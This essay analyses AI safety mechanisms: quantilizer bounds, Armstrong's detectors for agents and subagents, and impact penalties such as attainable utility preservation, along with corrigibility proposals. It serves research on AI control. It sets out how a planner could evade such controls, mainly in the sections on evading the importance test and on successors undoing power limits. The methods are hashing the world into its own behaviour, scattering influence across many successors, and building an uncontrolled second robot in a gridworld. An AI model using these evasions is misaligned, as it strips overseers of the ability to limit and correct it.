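Q(G) is the chance that the quantilizer picks an undercharged plan, and γ(G) is the total base probability of such plans. This bound is useful because it holds even if nobody can say which plans are undercharged. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected the apples.

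If γ(G) is one in a million and q is 0.01, the chance of picking an undercharged plan is at most 1 in 10,000 per decision. A planner that makes a decision every hour makes 10,000 in about 14 months. If the decisions are independent and each has the full 1-in-10,000 risk, the chance of picking at least one undercharged plan in that time is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With plain imitation, where q = 1, it would be about 1 percent.

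The bound also becomes useless if the base distribution contains many plans that are penalized too little. Suppose the people the planner imitates routinely delegate work to AI agents and automate their tasks, and 5 percent of their plans create dangerous successors that the scoring model misses. For a 0.05-quantilizer, the bound on the probability of choosing such a plan is 0.05/0.05 = 1, so every plan in the top 5 percent could be one of them.

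Quantilizing can nevertheless make a penalty more useful. In the three-plan example, a maximizer never chose the ordinary plan at any λ. Suppose instead that ordinary plans make up 97.5 percent of the base distribution, plans with recognized successors 2 percent, and plans with unrecognized successors 0.5 percent. With the same utilities of 10, 15 and 14, a 0.02-quantilizer chooses as follows:

| Penalty weight λ | Ordinary | Recognized successor | Unrecognized successor |
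|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Between 1 and 5 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Above 5 | 75% | 0% | 25% |

With a high enough λ, the planner avoids creating a successor three times out of four. The penalty still raises the chance of an unrecognized successor from 0 to 25 percent, so the designer has to decide whether the large fall in recognized successors justifies that increase. LessWrong's page on mild optimization similarly explains that, when an AI is penalized for its overall impact, a subtle flaw in the impact measure is less likely to cause a failure if the system optimizes less hard.

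The bound assumes that the quantilizer draws a complete plan at once. If it quantilizes every step separately, each step can multiply the probability of a sequence by 1/q. With q = 0.1 and six steps, the multiplier is a million, so a sequence with a base probability of one in a million could become certain. MIRI also reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

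Carey's experiments suggest that quantilizing may perform only modestly better than imitation. In three simulated tasks, systems trained to maximize a flawed objective all exploited the flaw, and quantilizers outperformed them on the true objective. But quantilizers substantially outperformed imitation only at controlling a hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball. A designer who mainly fears plans that receive too small a penalty might reasonably prefer imitation when the extra performance matters little.

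### Whether the bound makes a quantilizer stable

A quantilizer might have a reason to replace itself with something that doesn't quantilize, even if it seldom chooses a bad plan. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* (2023), a LessWrong post by Diffractor, begins with this objection. A planner that chooses at random between plans worth 10 and 14 gets 12 on average, but it could get 14 by rewriting itself to always choose the better plan. For any ordinary utility function, a random mixture is optimal only if every plan in it is optimal.

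Diffractor's answer is to replace the utility function with an infrafunction, which is in effect a set of possible utility functions. The planner judges each mixture of plans by the function in the set that gives it the lowest expected value. Quantilizing is the best response to one particular set. The planner has a utility function U, believes that U may be a corrupted version of the true function V, and knows only that the two are close on average under the base distribution:

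**E_γ[ |U − V| ] ≤ ε**

An example shows why randomizing then helps. Suppose the base distribution contains 100 equally likely plans and ε is 0.1. The best plan appears to be worth 14 points, the best ten average 12, and all 100 average 9. Each plan has a base probability of 0.01, so the best plan's true value could be 0.1/0.01 = 10 points lower than it appears. A planner that always picks that plan is therefore guaranteed only 4 points. If it picks at random from the best ten, the corruption can lower its average by at most 0.1/0.1 = 1 point, so it is guaranteed an average of 11. Picking at random from all 100 guarantees an average of 8.9.

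A planner that reasons this way has no motive to stop randomizing. Diffractor also proves that the planner can update the infrafunction as events unfold so that, judged from the start, following the updated version does at least as well as switching to any other goal. Diffractor acknowledges as a drawback that the update depends on what the planner would have done if events had gone differently.

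A commenter replied that most of the difficulty is hidden in the post's bound. The commenter was concerned with a more specific kind of reflective stability, in which a planner with a safeguard such as randomization almost never follows a plan that gets around the safeguard indirectly, for instance by building an optimizer without it. If the bound holds, an ordinary quantilizer already has this property, because any plan to build an optimizer that leads to low true utility must have a very low base probability. The same holds over several steps if the planner draws each action from the quantilizer's distribution over whole plans, conditional on the actions so far.

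The inference is sound, but a designer who assumes a small ε is also assuming that undercharged plans are rare. Suppose every plan in G looks at least 1,000 points better than it is. Then γ(G) can be at most ε/1,000. With ε = 0.01, that is one in 100,000, so a 0.01-quantilizer picks such a plan at most once in 1,000 decisions. But if routine delegation has raised γ(G) to 0.05, ε must be at least 50.

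The commenter doubted that designers could get a tight bound with normal quantilizers. Simple priors over plans don't clearly separate plans that create optimizers from those that don't, so plans that create optimizers may make up most of the highest-ranking part of the distribution. The commenter suggested drawing simple, conservative boundaries around familiar situations and plans, and having the planner assume a lower worst case whenever it crosses one. This rule could cover a successor's actions as well as the planner's own. It could also give the planner a reason to stop people from bringing about unfamiliar situations.

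Another commenter had pictured the base distribution as the behavior of an agent already known to be acceptably safe, such as a human working through a particular interface. Humans aren't quantilizers, so their actions wouldn't include "stop being a quantilizer", but they could still include "create a successor agent". If the distribution gave equal probability to building a successor that quantilizes and one that simply optimizes, this commenter saw no reason for the planner to prefer the quantilizer.

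The first commenter asked how anyone could know such an agent was safe without running it many times, including in its most dangerous behaviors. *Embedded Agency* leaves open the related question of how to estimate the expected error that a quantilizer's guarantee depends on.

If a designer draws n plans at random from the base distribution and finds no undercharged ones, they can be 95 percent confident that γ(G) is below about 3/n. Carey's hopping-robot dataset contained 3,835 demonstrations. A clean sample of that size would put γ(G) below about 0.0008, and a 0.01-quantilizer's chance of picking an undercharged plan below about 8 percent. Showing that γ(G) is below one in a million would take about 3 million clean plans. The designer can't use the scoring model to check the plans, because by definition it gives undercharged plans a low score. The observer who tracks the danger would have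 to examine all 3 million, or 6 million if that observer overlooked half of the dangerous successors.

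## Charging for influence instead of agency

A designer could avoid having to decide which systems are agents by penalizing large influence on the future, whatever produces it. Armstrong proposed a version of this in *Detecting agents and subagents*. An agent hidden in the natural movements of the solar system would be hard to find, but if half the sky suddenly starts turning into equipment for colonizing space, an AI is probably responsible.

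### The most important part of the world

Armstrong's test uses an imaginary agent that only wants to gather resources. This gatherer receives a description of the world at one moment but can pass only a little of it to a second copy of itself, which will then act. The gatherer would almost certainly mention a powerful AI, because nearly all other agents compete with the gatherer for resources. In a second version, the gatherer can change a few facts instead of reporting them. In both versions, whatever the gatherer chooses to report or change counts as the agent.

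A penalty could use the importance of what a plan leaves behind in place of its agency score:

**score(plan) = E_M[U | plan] − λ·E_M[I_O | plan]**

I_O is the importance according to a gatherer O. The observer is now an explicit part of the definition, so a designer has to specify the gatherer's goal, its knowledge and what it means to change a fact.

The goal matters because a gatherer seeking fuel might select the greenhouse's heating controller, while one seeking computing time might ignore the controller and select a server.

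To see why knowledge matters, suppose the second copy can collect fuel from a barn or from the greenhouse. The barn has 6 units. The greenhouse has 10 if there is no relearning controller and 2 if there is one, because the controller burns the rest. If the copy thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a controller, it expects 6 units from either place. Knowing whether there is one would raise its average to ½·6 + ½·10 = 8, so the information is worth 2 units. If the copy is 99 percent sure that there is a controller, the information raises its average by only 0.04 units, from 6 to 6.04. Removing a controller that is really there is worth 10 − 6 = 4 units in both cases, provided the copy learns of the change.

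In the reporting version, as in the agents-and-devices test, the penalty therefore shrinks as the observer learns what to expect. The changing version is the better basis for a penalty because it doesn't have this weakness.

Measuring influence still requires a counterfactual, a description of what the world would be like if the agent were replaced or altered. Replacing the controller with an empty shelf gives a value of 4 units, while replacing it with a thermostat that leaves 7 units of fuel gives only 1. Armstrong suggests imagining that a "thermodynamic miracle", an extremely unlikely physical accident, flipped the agent's motivation. This third counterfactual could give a third value.

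### Telling successors from other agents

The same test can find powerful successors, and Armstrong describes several signs that distinguish them from unrelated agents. A successor is evidence that a powerful agent existed earlier, so knowing about both is worth less than the sum of what each fact is worth alone. If each fact alone is worth 40 units and the two together are worth 50, the 30-unit shortfall suggests a connection.

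An observer can also track importance over time. If it suddenly drops in one place, the agent there has either failed or created a successor, and a simultaneous jump elsewhere points to a successor. The test can even show whether the planner has kept control. Changing the planner's goal is still very valuable if the planner has control, but otherwise the gatherer would rather change the successor.

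### Two ways to evade the test

Armstrong expects an AI under such a restriction to try to get around it, and considers two ways it might. One is to make everything look important. The AI could feed the positions of all the atoms in the solar system into a cryptographic hash, a function whose output changes unpredictably if any input changes, and base its behavior on the result. Every atom would then matter a great deal. For example, if a greenhouse controller did this with the positions of 1,000 flowerpots, moving any pot would change what the controller did.

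Armstrong replies that the atoms matter only because of the AI. In a counterfactual world without it, their positions would not be especially important. This comparison works if the observer knows what to remove. An observer who doesn't know could remove one candidate at a time and look for the one whose absence makes the flowerpots unimportant. But the observer would first have to divide the greenhouse into candidates, which again requires deciding where a system begins and ends.

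The other way to evade the penalty is to spread importance over many independent successors. If a planner with an importance of 100 creates 1,000 successors with an importance of 0.1 each, none stands out. To detect this, Armstrong proposes looking for strong, centralized importance that becomes dispersed.

Backups make successors harder to find. Suppose the planner installs 1,000 copies of the controller, any one of which can run the greenhouse alone. Changing one copy has no effect because the others take over, so each copy's importance is zero, and the total is zero too. An observer would see the planner's importance disappear without reappearing anywhere, which looks like a failure. To find the successors, the observer would have to consider changing many parts of the world at once.

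Armstrong thinks the AI is at a disadvantage in theory, because if it is going to have a large impact, the moment when somebody creates it or it escapes is very informative. He considers the definition underspecified rather than easy to hack. That seems fair, but whoever fills in the missing details also chooses the observer.

### Powerful things that are not agents

A commenter objected that this defines powerful things rather than agents, though they agreed that powerful things are extremely relevant. Armstrong had already accepted that the test doesn't exactly identify agents, but argued that anything it wrongly identified as an agent would also have to be very important.

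This is partly an advantage for a penalty. A plan that released a toxic gas would lose points even though the gas pursues no goal. But a plan that installed a large, simple boiler might lose more points than one that installed a small relearning controller, because the boiler uses more fuel. The penalty would also apply to useful influence. A cure for a plant disease could affect the greenhouse's future more than any controller, and a high enough λ would stop the planner from providing it.

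### No successors or no influential successors

In *The subagent problem is really hard*, written six months after the detector, Armstrong says that most methods for reducing an AI's impact stop its successors from having much influence, because that influence would count as the AI's own. They don't forbid the AI to create successors or require it to destroy them. He adds that his detector is more accurately described as finding influential decisions, such as creating a successor.

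Limiting influence is easier to specify, but Armstrong doubts that it is robust, because any surviving successors could exploit a loophole in the definition of "not much influence". He thinks the most promising approach is to motivate the AI to make its existence undetectable in the future, since it would then have to erase its successors along with its other traces. Undetectability also has to be defined relative to an observer, because one person may overlook a trace that is obvious to another. And the motive could backfire in a greenhouse, where the staff would want the planner to leave records they could inspect.

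One further option in *Tackling the subagent problem* is to restrict the AI's outputs to a set from which it cannot build anything. If the greenhouse planner may only choose a whole number of degrees from 15 to 25, it has 11 possible outputs, so each choice conveys at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5, bits. That is too little to write a program, and no agency test is needed to see this. But a year of daily choices adds up to more than 1,200 bits, and a planner with so few options can't do much else for the growers.

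Armstrong also considers limiting the AI's influence. One way is to require its interventions to be undisruptive or undetectable, and another is to use the importance test. He warns that the formal definition of importance has to match the informal one.

Another option is to let successors exist but keep them aligned with the original AI, so that a goal of shutting down would apply to all of them. Armstrong notes that nobody has a well-defined goal of this kind. It is not enough for the AI to accept corrections to its own goal, because that gives it no present reason to build successors that will obey its future goals.

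More recent work by Hudson makes this last option more precise but still requires recognizing successors. Hudson sets the penalty for creating agents that are not recursively corrigible higher than the largest possible difference in value between the planner's options, so no benefit can outweigh it. The planner can also reject updates to its successors without losing any reward, so it gains nothing by making them resist updates. If it accepts the updates, it receives the reward it would have received for rejecting them, plus a small bonus.

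Hudson suggests that, for now, designers could apply this penalty to actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That would miss most of the successors that people create today, because toolkits like OpenSage can create an agent without training a neural network.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an AI five separate goals in order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. The AI creates successors through an action labeled "spawn", and they inherit the same five goals. The model of the world lists all active successors. But the paper's examples of ordinary actions include "write", and the AI could write a program that somebody else's computer later runs. That program would not inherit the goals unless the designer had recognized it as a successor.

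Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility, though randomized checks are feasible over a limited number of steps. Armstrong and a commenter on his 2016 post both suspected that stopping a superintelligent AI from creating successors would be much harder than designing controls that it has no reason to evade by creating them.

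### How a successor undoes a limit on the planner's power

Some impact measures do give a planner a reason to build successors. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2020, penalizes an action for changing how well the planner could achieve various side goals:

**penalty(a) = Σ_i | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |**

Here s is the current state, and ∅ means doing nothing. Q_i is how well the planner could do at side goal i if it took the action and then pursued that goal as well as possible. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that an action strongly affecting many side goals probably also affects what people really care about.

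Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) shows how a successor can defeat this. A planner in a gridworld has to get a robot onto a blue button, and the only side goal is to reach a red button. Both rewards lose value with every turn of delay. Armstrong doesn't specify the rate, so this example assumes that each turn multiplies the reward by 0.95. The planner starts 8 moves from the red button, so its ability to reach that button is 0.95⁸, or about 0.66.

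Suppose the penalty compares this ability with what it would have been if the planner had never acted, and applies only to increases. The planner then has to stay at least 8 moves from the red button. A short corridor to the blue button runs right past the red one, so it has to take a winding corridor, which needs 28 turns. But it can also assemble a second robot from nearby parts and send that through the short corridor in 9 turns. If assembly takes 10 turns, the results are:

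| Who goes | Turns until the blue button | Reward | Penalty beside the red button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, winding corridor | 28 | 0.24 | none |
| Planner, short corridor | about 9 | about 0.63 | 0.29 × λ |
| Successor, short corridor | 19 | 0.38 | none |

The successor could press the red button in one move when it passes, but the penalty depends on what the *planner* could do, and the planner is still 8 moves away. At λ = 10, the planner would be penalized 2.9 points for passing the red button itself, which is more than the blue button is worth, so its best choice is to build the successor.

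This works only if the planner gives up control of the successor. If the successor would obey an order to turn toward the red button, the planner could reach that button through the successor, and the penalty would apply. A limit on the planner's power can therefore reward it for building a successor that doesn't take orders, whereas Armstrong, Hudson and Nayebi want successors to be controllable.

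The successor isn't completely free in this example. If it were going to press the red button, the planner could achieve the side goal just by waiting, so the planner's measured ability would rise. Armstrong describes the effect as weakening a ban on gaining the *power* to do something into a ban on doing it.

Even that restriction disappears if the penalty compares each action only with doing nothing on that turn. Once the successor is running, the planner does nothing from then on, so its action is identical to the one it is compared with, and the penalty is zero whatever the successor does. To avoid a penalty at the moment of activation, the planner programs the successor to wait two turns before moving.

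The obvious fix is to include the successor's abilities in the penalty, but this requires a test for agency, which the impact measure was supposed to make unnecessary. Armstrong argues that the designer would first have to identify the successor and say what else it could have done. A mindless robot that always goes straight could do the successor's job, and so could a rolling boulder, but it makes little sense to ask what would happen if the boulder "decided" to turn.

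Another repair is to measure changes in the world without mentioning the planner. Armstrong's "twenty billion questions" measure uses a very long list of facts and penalizes changes to them. His results for different measures depend on the baseline, the world with which the penalty compares the actual one:

| What the penalty limits | Baseline: the planner does nothing this turn | Baseline: the planner never acted |
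|---|---|---|
| Changes to listed facts | A successor undoes it | It holds |
| The planner losing abilities | A successor undoes it | It holds |
| The planner gaining abilities | A successor undoes it | A successor mostly undoes it |

These results come from small examples and some supporting mathematics, so they don't show how easily a planner could do this in practice. With many side goals, a successor would have to satisfy many constraints at once. Armstrong answers that an intelligent successor could do this better than a simple machine, and that it only has to reduce the penalty. A planner may not need a successor, since it can lower its measured power by restricting its own future actions. For example, it could block itself from turning and then walk straight past the red button.

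Commenters disagreed about the lesson. One said that if a couple's son breaks a vase, who is responsible depends partly on his age. This commenter expected a robust measure to need similar knowledge about its surroundings, because a simple one can't distinguish successors from humans. Another replied that simple measures already work in complex environments and that responsibility is a distraction. The gridworld supports the first commenter on the narrow point about responsibility, since the penalty failed by ignoring who had sent the second robot.

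### Which choices remain

Penalizing influence instead of agency removes several of the observer's choices. The observer no longer has to list possible goals, compare them with mechanical descriptions or decide how much adaptation makes something an agent. Two observers could disagree about all of these and still agree on how much fuel a plan will use.

The designer also has to choose a baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that methods for avoiding side effects still typically measure deviations from a baseline, often one where the agent does nothing. It also describes a reference value that Kosoy proposed in 2021, the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human. This is a standard for performance, but a designer could adapt it to impact.

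Suppose the greenhouse is at 18 °C, the planner would raise it to 20, and the penalty is 1 point per degree of difference. If nobody acted, the temperature would fall to 5 overnight. If the planner left the heating to the staff, they would also raise the temperature to 20.

| Baseline | Temperature | Penalty for reaching 20 °C |
|---|---|---|
| The greenhouse as it is now | 18 °C | 2 |
| Nobody acts | 5 °C | 15 |
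| The staff decide | 20 °C | 0 |

All three observers predict the same temperature after the plan. The third baseline seems the most sensible here, but it requires predicting what the staff would do, and it would remove the penalty for a dangerous successor if the staff would have installed one themselves.

The designer also has to choose what to measure. Victoria Krakovna, who helped develop an earlier impact measure called relative reachability, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. Counting every change equally would penalize rearranging dust as much as disabling an off switch. The designer could instead count only the changes people care about, but then observers with different values will set different penalties.

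*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* makes this choice more flexible. It replaces the Q-values in attainable utility preservation with arbitrary scoring functions, and the fixed penalty weight with one calibrated during use. The calibration gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. Somebody still has to choose the scoring functions, and if those functions don't detect a successor, calibration would be unlikely to raise the penalty for creating it.

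The penalty also depends on what the observer believes. Nayebi calculates the low-impact term from beliefs about the world before and after an action, averaging the changes in expected utility over several side goals. Suppose the side goals are a working off switch and a full fuel tank. The switch works now, and the plan to install the relearning controller affects only the switch. The staff think the switch has a 50 percent chance of still working afterward, and the auditor thinks it has a 95 percent chance. The staff's penalty is (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25, and the auditor's is (0.05 + 0)/2 = 0.025. Adding eight side goals that the plan doesn't affect would cut both penalties to a fifth. However, Nayebi also protects the off switch with a separate, higher-priority term.

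The staff and the auditor disagree by a factor of ten, as observers did under the agency tests. But here they disagree about whether a switch will work, which they can settle by pressing it. If the auditor studied the controller's code and found that the controller was certain to disable the switch, the auditor's penalty would rise from 0.025 to 0.5. Under the agents-and-devices test, the same study could have lowered the penalty almost to zero.
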